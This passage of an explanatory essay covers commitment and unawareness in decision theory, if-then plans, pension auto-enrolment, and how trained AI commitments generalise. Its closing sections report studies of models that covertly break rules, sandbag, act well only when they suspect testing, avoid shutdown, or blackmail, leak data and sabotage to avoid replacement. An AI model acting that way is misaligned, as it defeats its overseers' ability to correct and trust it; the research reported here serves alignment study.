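| Before the call | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 for C as a whole | |
| After dividing C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

A is still twice as likely as B, because the news contradicted neither of them. C is now less likely relative to both, because the news contradicted part of it. Piermont shows that, in general, if the evidence contradicts no part of two old possibilities, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, and if it contradicts part of only one, the ratio can shift only in favour of the other.

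The rule constrains beliefs less as the evidence gets stranger. It doesn't determine how the patient should divide C between its variants. If the evidence does not fully contain any possibility the agent had considered, the rule allows almost any change of belief, and Piermont compares such a discovery to a paradigm shift. If Alice had originally considered nothing more specific than "I face an opponent", the rule permits any value of p. Staying closed-minded would not avoid the difficulty, because she would then be acting as if p were zero.

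### Declining to commit at all

An agent that expects to be surprised might prefer to wait before committing. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people can often predict that they will become aware of something without being able to predict what it will be.

Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, examines how an agent chooses when he suspects that there are things he is unaware of. Suppose Hal will get a new phone in six months but must tell his mother today which one to buy. If he is uncertain only about prices, he can leave her a contingent plan, which names a phone for every combination of prices. He is also content to leave a plan if there is a phone he has never heard of and it doesn't occur to him that there could be one. But if he suspects that a better phone exists and cannot name it, no plan he can write is sure to get him the phone he would choose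 if he waited.

Piermont calls a contingent plan acceptable if the agent knows now that, whatever happens, the option the plan prescribes will be available and the agent will not know of a better one. A fully aware agent always has an acceptable plan if the number of possible states of the world is finite. An agent that is not fully aware may have none. Suppose that only x and y exist in one state, and that the other state also has z, which is better than both. An acceptable plan would have to prescribe z in the second state, but an agent that is unaware of z can't write that down. Conversely, Piermont proves that if an agent finds every contingent plan unacceptable, it must know that there may be something it is unaware of.

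An experimenter could test whether an agent suspects its own unawareness without mentioning any unfamiliar option. The agent writes a plan and names the smallest payment it would accept to be bound by it. The experimenter then draws a sum at random. If the sum is at least that large, the agent receives it and is bound by the plan. Otherwise, the agent chooses later. An agent with an acceptable plan would name zero, so a positive amount indicates that the agent suspects it is unaware of something.

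Telling such an agent about a new option can make it less willing to commit, even if the option is good. In another of Piermont's examples, an employer and a worker negotiate over what the worker will do in each of two possible states. The worker compares each offer with what he thinks he could get by turning it down. Learning of a new option makes him more optimistic about what else he might discover, so he demands more.

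| Offer | Employer gets in states 1 and 2 | Worker gets | Worker demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options the worker knows, with a payment of 1 in state 2 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| New option in state 2, no payment | 4 and 4 | 3 and 5 | 6 and 5 |
| New option in state 2, with a payment of 3 in state 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 |

With the new option and no payment, the employer and the worker would each do better in state 2 than under the first offer, and no worse in any other state. But the worker would refuse. The employer could get him to accept by paying him 3, but if the states are equally likely, the employer would then average 2.5, compared with 3 under the first offer. So the employer conceals the new option, unlike Alice's opponent, who gained by making her aware of more.

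If the employer can leave the contract open for state 2, he can reveal the new option when that state arises, and the worker will accept it. Piermont acknowledges that a worker might take the missing clause as a hint that the employer is hiding something, but leaves the consequences to later work. Similarly, as Bratman (1999) observes in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, people often settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in over time.

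Waiting suits Hal because his preferences don't shift while he waits. An open plan has a different drawback for the gym agent, which would fill in the missing part using its later weights. If it is sophisticated and does not bind itself, it never buys the membership and gets 0 instead of the 1 that a binding plan would have given it. Judged by its starting weights, it should refuse to commit only if it expects the freedom to respond to surprises to be worth more than 1, after allowing for how badly it would use that freedom.

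### When to reopen a resolution

Philosophers of action have asked when a person should reconsider a decision. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman notes that people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another. They would get little done if they reopened every decision, so they rely on habits that determine when they reconsider. Bratman judges a failure to reconsider by whether it came from a habit that is reasonable to have. He restricts this test to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", keeping to a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

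Richard Holton applies a similar test to resolutions. According to Ginet's review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton defines a resolution as an intention to do something together with a further intention not to abandon the first when an expected temptation arises. It is reasonable to have a habit of not reconsidering a resolution without new and relevant information, and also to reconsider it when the reasons for making it no longer hold.

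This test doesn't specify which weights the agent should use when it reconsiders. Suppose the gym agent learns that the benefit of exercise will be 31 instead of 30. This information is new and relevant, and it strengthens the case for the original plan. But if the agent reconsiders using today's weights, exercising is worth −16 + 31/2 = −0.5, so it goes home despite the good news about exercise. Letting an agent reconsider is therefore risky if it is only bound by its commitment, unless it also keeps to its starting weights. An agent repaired by fixed-date evaluation can reconsider as often as it likes without this risk.

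People also learn many things that should not make them reconsider a commitment. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, imagine a diner who struggles to choose, orders the salmon, and then sees other delicious dishes on their way to other tables. He expected to see such dishes and to waver, and changing the order would be a nuisance. They argue that keeping an intention in such circumstances takes a capacity separate from the capacities to judge what is best and to decide on it. News that the salmon had made other customers ill, however, would justify reconsidering. Brian Hedden, quoted in Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), proposes a test that separates the two cases. Under this test, people who usually form sensible intentions and usually reconsider because of temptation should not reconsider without strong evidence that this case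 is different.

Liberman doubts that Holton's second intention, the intention not to reconsider, would hold even then. Temptation makes it seem to a smoker that she has a reason to smoke. If she can't reasonably smoke without first reconsidering her resolution, she will also seem to herself to have an equally strong reason to reconsider, so both intentions come under the same pressure. Liberman suggests replacing the second intention with a desire to keep the first, which she thinks can block a temptation that an intention cannot. If Liberman is right about the pressure, a tempted person will also be inclined to treat minor facts as important discoveries.

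Sun (2023), in *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, argues that making a resolution gives a person an additional reason to keep it, much as a promise does. A discovery would then have to outweigh that reason as well as the original ones. The gym agent's starting weights imply that it should give up exercising once the harm from the injury exceeds 6, but on Sun's account it might reasonably keep going if the harm is slightly greater than that.

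Bratman and Holton disagree most clearly about a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. Someone offers you a large reward if on Monday you form the intention to drink an unpleasant toxin on Wednesday. You will receive the money on Tuesday, so by Wednesday you have no reason to drink. Bratman thinks you would be irrational not to reconsider on Wednesday. He also thinks you should not form an intention if you believe you should rationally revise it when the time comes, so on his view nobody could rationally intend to drink the toxin.

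Holton thinks this principle is too strong if it covers intentions that a person would revise only if he reconsidered them. Holton (2009, *Strength of Will*, lecture notes) gives the example of a captain whose ship is under attack from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. The captain could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but he expects more attacks that will need his attention. He therefore plans to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the best moment comes. He would find a more economical plan if he reconsidered, but it is reasonable for him not to reconsider. Holton does think it is irrational to reconsider a plan, conclude that one should revise it, and then carry on with it anyway.

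Ginet suggests why an ordinary resolution is rational when a resolution to drink the toxin isn't. Someone who resolves to resist a temptation believes that any later change of mind would be a mistake, whereas someone who resolves to drink the toxin believes that a later change of mind would be correct.

Alice is in much the same position as the toxin drinker. Her commitment to daring is useful because it makes an ordinary opponent swerve, and she gets that benefit before she has to carry the commitment out. Once an opponent has dared, carrying it out can only hurt her. Bratman proposes that a person should stick to a plan against his current judgement if he would later be glad he did and would regret having given in. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman offers this test because resolute choice is too rigid and sophisticated choice can't explain why people should sometimes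 hold firm. On this test Alice should swerve at any value of p, since she would never regret losing 1 instead of 10. Open-minded Alice disagrees if p is below 1/10, because she judges whole policies and so counts the opponents who swerved.

Holton's position is more favorable to Alice. Holton asks how we would bring up children in a world full of toxin cases, and notes that we already teach them not to reopen a question after making a promise. If Alice often met opponents who could predict her, a habit of not reconsidering after a dare might be well worth having. But the same habit would make her crash into crazy opponents, so she would again need to estimate how common they are.

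### Ignoring some information but not the rest

Later debate has turned to partial updatelessness, in which an agent commits to ignoring some information and responding to the rest. If an agent could learn three facts, it has eight possible commitments, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. A real agent cannot list everything it might learn, so it would need a rule for sorting information as it arrives. The rule could be simple, such as disregarding anything an opponent says, or elaborate, such as running the agent's full reasoning on each item. Others can predict a simple rule more easily, which makes the commitment more convincing. An elaborate rule makes finer distinctions, but in applying it the agent may have the thought it wanted to avoid.

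Alice might decide to revise her policy when she thinks of a possibility herself, but ignore any that her opponent's conduct suggests. Ordinary opponents could then no longer gain by daring. But if she would never think of crazy opponents until one dared, this rule makes her closed-minded in practice, and it is worth −5 at p = 1/2.

She can instead account for her suspicion of the opponent's motives in p. Suppose she thinks that either half of all opponents are crazy or only one in twenty are, and that opponents' conduct may have misled her into believing the higher figure. She should ignore the new possibility only if the higher figure has less than a one-in-nine chance of being right. At one in nine, her overall probability of a crazy opponent is 1/10, the same threshold as before. An open-minded agent can therefore allow for manipulation and still think about what it has been shown.

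A more serious objection is that open-mindedness does not end the race to commit first. If opponents know that Alice yields once she takes crazy opponents seriously, they have a reason to become crazy themselves by committing to dare whatever she does. Her open-mindedness does not create this incentive, since she would also have yielded to them if she had been fully aware from the start. The open-minded policy makes early commitment less dangerous by correcting commitments that an agent made in ignorance, and it gives the agent less reason to fear further thought. But other agents can still choose their commitments to influence the agent's revised probabilities.

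What an agent observes is also hard to separate from what it works out. An agent that refuses to update on anything it sees might still think of new strategies by reasoning about the game. If it expects such thoughts to make it yield, it has a motive to stop thinking and commit while it is still ignorant.

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds: staying open-minded takes more computation, the agent expects it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or other agents respond better to it if it is closed-minded, perhaps because that makes it easier to predict. They leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its beliefs. The gym agent meets the second condition for its weights, since it knows that they will shift in a way it rejects, but it has no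 such reason to ignore the news about its back.

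## What people do when their plans and commitments do not fit the case

Psychologists can create a small commitment in the laboratory by asking people to form an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". They compare these people with others who have the same goal but no such plan, and they can put both groups in situations that the plan doesn't mention. Taken literally, the plan covers only X, so it doesn't specify what to do in those situations.

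People treat a plan to do Y in situation X less literally than this. On the usual account, from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, someone with such a plan notices X more readily and has linked it so closely to Y that she does Y without further thought. In *More than planned*, Bieleke, Legrand and colleagues (2018) expected two side effects. The link might spread to situations that resemble X, as conditioned responses do. And because forming the link takes mental effort, the person might do worse in situations that don't resemble X, even when those situations call for Y.

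### Sorting shapes

Bieleke and colleagues ran three experiments in which people sorted shapes by pressing one of two keys. Each participant had one target shape, such as an empty square. Some adopted the goal of sorting the target as fast as possible, and the others planned that if they saw the target, they would press the correct key as quickly as possible. Everyone then sorted the full set, so the researchers could compare the two groups on shapes other than the target.

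The third experiment gave the clearest results. It began with 93 women, but the researchers dropped 13 whose answers were little better than guesses. Empty rectangles and filled triangles required one key, and filled rectangles and empty triangles required the other. The table uses an empty square as the target and labels its key "left". The percentages follow from the paper's regression estimates.

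| Shape | Correct key | Speed with a plan | Accuracy with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty square (the target) | Left | 11% faster | No clear difference |
| Other empty rectangles | Left | 9% faster | No clear difference |
| Filled rectangles | Right | No clear difference | Odds of a correct answer 44% lower |
| Filled triangles | Left | 6% faster, not significant | Odds of a correct answer 46% lower |
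| Empty triangles | Right | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The plan also affected how people responded to the other empty rectangles, where it helped, and apparently to the filled rectangles, where it led them to press the wrong key. Although the plan listed only one case, it worked somewhat like a rule for cases that shared its features. Bieleke and colleagues compare the wrong key presses to taking the usual route to work at the weekend.

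The filled triangles are harder to interpret. They required the planned key, yet people with a plan were more likely to miss it. These people may also have responded a little faster to the filled triangles, so haste could explain some of the errors. If planning had simply used up attention, people should have done worse on the empty triangles too, and they did not. Bieleke and colleagues suggest that strengthening the link between the square and the left key may weaken the links from the square to the right key and from other shapes to the left key, without affecting other links.

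In the first experiment, with 127 women, those with a plan were about 4 per cent faster on the target and 3 per cent faster on similar shapes, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the second, with 64 participants, planning had no reliable benefit even on the target, which the researchers attribute to the small sample and an easy task. They count the first and third experiments as support for spreading, but most of the evidence comes from the third.

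### Drivers and plans for other roads

Brewster, Elliott and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional or unconditional?*, tested plans against a hard-to-break habit. Of 228 volunteers with driving licences, they kept the 139 who reported speeding more than they intended to, because a plan can't help people who already do what they intend. Three groups wrote plans for avoiding speeding in three tempting situations, and a control group read road-safety messages instead. Everyone then drove a simulated route with a 30 mph limit, where a car tailgated them, a slow vehicle held them up and then pulled over, and a line of cars overtook them.

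The groups differed in how well their plans matched the route. The effects in the table are differences from the control group, in standard deviations, in the share of the distance driven while speeding.

| Situations in the plans | Drivers | Effect on speeding |
|---|---|---|
| The same as on the route | 32 | −0.72 |
| Similar, such as leaving stationary traffic | 34 | −0.95 |
| Different, such as traffic lights turning red | 40 | −0.23, not significant |

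Plans for similar situations worked about as well as plans for the exact ones. Two of the researchers judged which situations were similar, because they had no scale for measuring similarity. Plans had no detectable effect in different situations, but this is weak evidence that they have none, since a study with only 40 drivers and 33 controls could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also could not have detected the harm that appeared with the filled rectangles, because slowing down was always the right response.

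An older null result has a similar limit. Brewster and colleagues describe an experiment by Webb and Sheeran (2007) in which people planned to respond especially quickly when they saw the non-word "avenda" in a word-search puzzle. They did respond quickly to it, but were no faster or slower than other participants on puzzles containing other words. Those words, such as "kaved", looked quite unlike "avenda", though, and a near match such as "avenga" might have triggered the plan.

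### Missing a better route

A plan can also make people overlook unplanned opportunities to reach their goal. Masicampo and Baumeister (2012), in *Committed but closed-minded*, found that people with a specific plan were less likely to carry out the planned act when another opportunity for it came up. Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Oettingen had found the same in 2007. Bieleke and colleagues point out that the opportunities in both studies came up unexpectedly during the task. In their own study, participants had seen and practised every shape beforehand, so the filled triangles were outside the plan but not unforeseen. The earlier studies are therefore closer to the case of an agent that meets a choice it never considered.

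Even those studies are not quite about unawareness, because someone who overlooks an unexpected opportunity may have known that such opportunities exist. She is also not necessarily closed-minded in Macé and colleagues' sense, since she may never consider the alternative.

Bieleke and colleagues cite evidence that making many plans for the same goal is not a good remedy, and that a plan is less effective when it includes several responses. They suggest that people instead ask themselves why they want to reach the goal, which makes them more willing to switch to other means. This resembles moving from a list of acts to an objective. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that the cost of a planned act also affects how rigidly people stick to it.

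All of this evidence depends on if-then plans working, and their effects vary widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations across many kinds of goal, but only 0.14 to 0.37 for health behaviour that researchers measured objectively. Brewster and colleagues also measured speeding objectively, so their 0.95 is probably on the high side. *The Best Laid Plans* reports a failure to reproduce a standard laboratory effect, in which a plan speeds up responses on a task where people must react to some signals and ignore others. That test used a planned cue, so it doesn't directly show whether a plan's effects spread to unplanned situations, but they can't spread if the plan has no effect on its own cue.

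### Binding savings and leaving credit free

A person who restricts one choice may still act on the same impatience through another. A worker who puts money into a pension she can't easily touch, for example, can keep up her spending by borrowing and end up little richer than before. Automatic enrolment, in which an employer signs workers up for a pension unless they opt out, lets economists measure both workers' savings and their debts.

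Enrolment is an imperfect example of commitment, because the employer arranges it and the worker can leave. It is also a poor example of an unforeseen choice, because most workers already know that they can borrow, and enrolment leaves them free to do so.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Borrowing to Save?*, studied civilian employees of the US Army. From August 2010 the Army automatically enrolled new employees in a savings plan at 3 per cent of their pay, while earlier employees had to sign up. The researchers compared 32,072 people hired in the year before the change with 26,802 hired in the year after. There was reason to expect borrowing, because another study found that the typical federal employee had only enough accessible money on the day before payday to cover five days of spending.

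Four years after hiring, automatic enrolment had raised total contributions by 4.1 per cent of a year's salary. Its effects on credit were as follows, with debts given as a percentage of first-year salary.

| Outcome | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score, in standard deviations | 0.001 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| Debt other than car loans and first mortgages | −0.6 | −2.4 to 1.2 |
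| Debt passed to collection agencies | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.1 |
| Car loans | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.3 |
| First mortgages | 2.2 | −5.1 to 9.5 |

These results are good evidence that enrolment did not cause widespread financial distress. They are less informative about whether workers offset their own extra saving by borrowing, because that saving was small. Most of the extra money came from the employer, and workers' own contributions rose by only 1.4 per cent of a year's salary on average, partly because some people who would otherwise have chosen to save more stayed at the 3 per cent default. An increase in debt of 1.2 per cent of salary, at the top of the interval, would have offset most of that saving, but the data are equally compatible with a fall in debt.

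The findings on secured loans depend on the method. Beshears, Laibson and Madrian (2017) reported a significant rise in car loans in a draft. In the 2020 version, the increases in car loans and first mortgages are significant only under some alternative methods. The published article, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022), notes a possible increase in first mortgages in foreclosure but finds little other evidence of distress. A larger car loan does not show that the borrower is poorer, because the loan also pays for a car.

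### A larger study in Britain

Several of the same economists later found that debt did rise. The British government required small employers to begin automatic enrolment on dates set by the last two digits of their payroll tax numbers, which are effectively random. Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, used these dates to compare workers at about 160,000 firms with 2 to 29 employees over the first 41 months after enrolment.

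Each month of enrolment added £32 to £38 to the average enrolled worker's pension and £7 to unsecured debt, such as overdrafts and personal loans. (Beshears and colleagues have since revised the pension figure to £33 to £39.) The added debt equalled about a fifth of the extra pension saving, or about half of what workers themselves put in. After 41 months, the share of workers with a mortgage was also 1.9 percentage points higher, from a baseline of 38 per cent. Yet the share who had defaulted on a loan in the previous six years fell by 1.6 percentage points and credit scores rose slightly, which suggests that workers were not borrowing recklessly to make up for lost pay.

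The Army result is consistent with the British one. Beshears and colleagues calculate that they cannot rule out, from the Army data, a rise in debt (again excluding car loans and first mortgages) of up to 28 per cent of the extra total contributions. The British estimate of 19 to 23 per cent is within that range.

The £7 could arise even if workers' preferences stay consistent over time, so it may not measure how much impatient workers offset their committed saving. Of the extra pension money, £19 to £23 a month came from employers and tax relief. A worker who wanted to spread this new wealth evenly over her life would have to borrow to spend some of it now, because she can't withdraw it. Beshears and colleagues also suggest that some people borrowed to cover the costs of buying a home, and that others didn't notice the drop in their take-home pay and went on spending as before.

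A better test would raise workers' own contributions without increasing the employer's. Beshears and colleagues think people might respond differently then, because borrowing can be worthwhile when it brings in an employer contribution but usually isn't when it only funds the worker's own saving.

Other studies of pensions and bank customers differ on how much requiring or encouraging one financial choice affects the rest of a person's finances. Choukhmane and Palmer (2023) estimated that when Britain's minimum pension contribution later increased, workers cut spending by £0.34 and added £0.79 to their credit card balances for every £1 they lost in take-home pay. These estimates are best treated as rough because they add up to more than £1. In the British enrolment study, by contrast, credit card debt did not rise significantly. Chetty and colleagues (2014) estimated that Danish workers undid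 about 30 per cent of compulsory pension saving by borrowing more and saving less elsewhere. Medina and Pagel (2021) found that bank customers who were sent text messages encouraging them to save did save more, and their consumer debt stayed the same. In another study by Medina, however, reminders to pay credit card bills reduced late fees but increased overdraft fees.

These studies show that researchers can measure whether an arrangement holds separately from what people do outside it. In Britain, only 14 per cent of the workers in the sample opted out in the first month, but the new debt could not have been inferred from that figure alone. The size of the debt depends on British workers' access to credit and on how hard it is to withdraw from a pension. An artificial agent with other ways of binding itself might rule out both borrowing and withdrawing, or leave open an option that no household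 has, so the size of the debt does not predict how such an agent would behave.

Job changes come closer to testing whether enrolment changes people's preferences, because the old employer's arrangement does not cover the new pension. Choukhmane (2023) found that workers whose employer had enrolled them automatically contributed less to their next employer's pension if they had to sign up themselves. Choi and colleagues (2023) found that workers subject to automatic enrolment or automatic increases in contributions withdrew a larger share of their savings when they left their employer. If enrolment had made workers more patient, we would expect them to contribute more and withdraw less. But a worker who starts a new job with a larger pension has less need to save, so she might contribute less even if her preferences had been consistent all along.

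## Whether trained commitments generalise as trained goals do

Automatic enrolment changed how much workers saved, but it was hard to tell whether it changed what they wanted. Telling what training has changed in an AI system is even harder. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for some behaviour and adjust its parameters to make that behaviour more likely. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further, often on examples of what it should produce. If a system learns through either method to keep its plans, everything it has learned is in the same parameters, so it has no contract or pension account that can be examined separately from its preferences.

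Generalisation is how behaviour learned in training extends to situations that training did not include. Two systems that behave identically in training can generalise differently if they have learned different things.

### Four things an agent could have learned

Suppose a developer trains a version of the gym agent on hundreds of similar problems. Each time, the agent buys a gym membership, plans to exercise, and gets a reward if it does. It could earn every reward after learning any of the following:

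- a list of acts, such as exercising after buying a gym membership
- a rule tied to some feature of the training problems, such as going through with anything it has paid for
- an objective that makes the acts worth doing, such as choosing by its starting weights
- a picture of itself as an agent that keeps its commitments

Lists, rules and objectives were also the three ways of wording a commitment. A self-image covers any commitment, on any subject, that the agent recognises as its own.

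Three new situations would distinguish these possibilities. In the first, the agent has paid for a cookery class and planned to attend, but going turns out not to be worth the effort by either the agent's starting weights or its present ones. In the second, it gets the unforeseen offer of lessons at date 7, which is worth accepting only by its starting weights. In the third, it has promised to water a friend's plants for no payment, and the trip is not worth the effort by either set of weights. The table assumes that the agent follows its present weights wherever its training doesn't settle the choice.

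| What the agent learned | Cookery class | Lessons | Friend's plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of acts | Skips it | Declines | Stays at home |
| Rule about payment | Attends | Declines | Stays at home |
| Objective | Skips it | Accepts | Stays at home |
| Self-image | Attends | Declines | Waters them |

The predictions for the self-image are the least certain, since an agent that sees itself as reliable might still think it reasonable to drop a dull class. An agent could also learn a mixture of these.

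*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a formal version of the problem, for an agent that meets only states it never visited in training. The rewards attached to those states had no effect on training, so they can be rearranged without making the agent's training behaviour any less optimal. Suppose that under one reward function the agent would accept shutdown in a new situation. Shutdown must then have a higher reward than each of the n states that the agent could keep returning to instead. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any one of those states gives another reward function that fits the training equally well but makes the agent avoid shutdown. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, there are n that don't.

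This argument relies on counting reward functions. It shows that the training data don't determine the agent's goal, but it doesn't show which goal the agent will probably learn, because training does not pick among reward functions at random. Experiments are more useful for predicting that.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of an agent that stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the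 coin to the end of the level. The agent didn't ignore the coin completely, since it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They rewarded a third agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

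Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for such failures. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, and a substitute goal must correlate with the intended one in training but not afterwards. Agents are more likely to learn the substitute if it is simpler or gives more frequent feedback.

The right kind of variety in training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level later found it anywhere in the level. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area. *CoinRun* (2023) tried a different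 remedy, letting the agent keep learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there.

An agent that failed in the same way with commitments would be good at keeping them but would keep the wrong ones. It might remember its plans and resist temptation, yet sit through the cookery class because it had paid for it. Or it might treat keeping commitments as the chest-opening agent treated keys, and make pointless promises just to keep them.

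A commitment can also fail in a way that has no close counterpart in CoinRun. An agent whose learned goal doesn't carry over to a new setting is likely to flounder unless another goal replaces it. But when a commitment doesn't carry over, the agent still has the preferences that the commitment was holding back, and can pursue them competently, as the gym agent does when it declines the lessons. To an observer, this could look just like goal misgeneralisation, although the agent had the "wrong" goal all along.

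### Training on a written rule

One way to train a commitment is to write it down and train the system to apply it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes one such method, deliberative alignment. Developers give a capable reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policies, and the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. The developers then fine-tune the same model or another one to produce that reasoning and answer in response to the request.

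Schoen and colleagues tested this method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a collaboration between Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 evaluations that were unlike the training data and covered more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

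The rule therefore carried over well, but it is less clear which rule the model had learned. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be taking a test. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A model that had learned to avoid covert actions only when somebody might be checking would have done equally well in training. Being checked would then play the same role as the right-hand end of the level in CoinRun. Whether behaviour is checked is harder to vary in training than the position of a coin, because developers can only reward or penalise behaviour that they or their software observe.

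*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model, the model before that training. This fits the idea that training can add a constraint while leaving older tendencies in place. But unsafe answers may come from habit, and they are weaker evidence of a preference than a sustained effort to get around the constraint would be.

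### Anthropic's case for judgement over rules

Anthropic trains its Claude language models using *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. An earlier version was a list of standalone principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it came to think that models need to know why it wants certain behaviour if they are to apply broad principles in new situations.

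According to the constitution, strict rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't be written in advance for every situation, and a model may follow them even where doing so defeats their purpose. Anthropic therefore favours firm rules mainly where mistakes would have severe consequences, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give others a reason to manipulate it. Alice's willingness to reconsider after a dare gave ordinary opponents such a reason once they learned of it.

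Anthropic otherwise prefers judgement because it thinks Claude is capable enough to use it, as an experienced professional would, and because it thinks judgement combined with a few well-understood rules generalises better than unexplained rules. The second reason draws on the idea that a model learns a self-image from narrow training. For example, developers might train Claude always to recommend professional help when a user discusses emotional topics, even when this does the user no good. Anthropic worries that Claude would then see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping people, and would act that way elsewhere.

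The document contains something close to a commitment in the strict sense. Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when that conflicts with its other values and "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning". The commitment is meant to hold whatever else Claude prefers, in case training has given it bad values without anybody noticing. However, Anthropic also hopes that Claude will value oversight and agree with the reasons for it, in which case fewer of Claude's preferences would conflict with the commitment.

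### Same examples, different lessons

Two studies from May 2026 tested whether reasons improve generalisation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before fine-tuning in which a model is trained on synthetic documents about the principles it is supposed to follow.

In their simplest experiment, they trained one copy of a language model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a concern for affordability. They trained another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had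 a weaker effect. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to attribute the behaviour to the value, not just mention the two together.

The researchers then tested models in a situation more like a temptation. They put the models in charge of a company's email, where the models discovered that the company might replace them and had a chance to prevent it by, for example, leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, with no tools and no threat of replacement. The table gives the share of tests in which each model took a harmful action.

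| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment. With many more examples, this method caught up with the other on Qwen3-32B, and both brought the rate close to zero. Reading the reasons beforehand therefore reduced the number of examples needed, but it would take a harder test to tell whether it also led to better final behaviour.

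Li and colleagues also compared three documents built on the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data for each. One contained the rules alone, one added explanations, and one added more detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, which supports giving reasons but also supports writing longer lists of rules.

Explanations had a clearer advantage on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

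| Document | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

An agent that is bound but not repaired has a motive to do this, just as the gym agent had a motive to undervalue the lessons. A model that wants to avoid replacement could persuade itself that its rules allow it to leak data. A model might also misapply a rule because it doesn't understand it. Explanations would help in either case.

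In the LessWrong comments on *Model spec midtraining*, one reader suggested that a model which already has a sense of itself might treat the documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and play along. One of the researchers replied that they normally use the documents before a model has learned that it is an assistant, but made an exception for the tests about replacement to see whether the method worked on finished models. The objection therefore applies to the replacement tests, where it matters most.

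### Learning to refuse and learning why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar experiments at Anthropic, which measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three honeypots, test situations that tempt a system to do something wrong. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first generated thousands of situations like the tests and trained the model on responses in which it behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. They then trained it on responses in which it behaved equally well but also discussed its ethical reasons, and the improvement was much larger.

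| Training data | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

In the last row, the model never faced a temptation in training. It only advised people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and it needed about a twenty-eighth as much data as the model in the row above. The model couldn't have learned this from a list of acts, because it performed none of the relevant acts in training. It more likely learned an objective or a picture of itself. The quality of the advice mattered, though. When the researchers omitted a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to match the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

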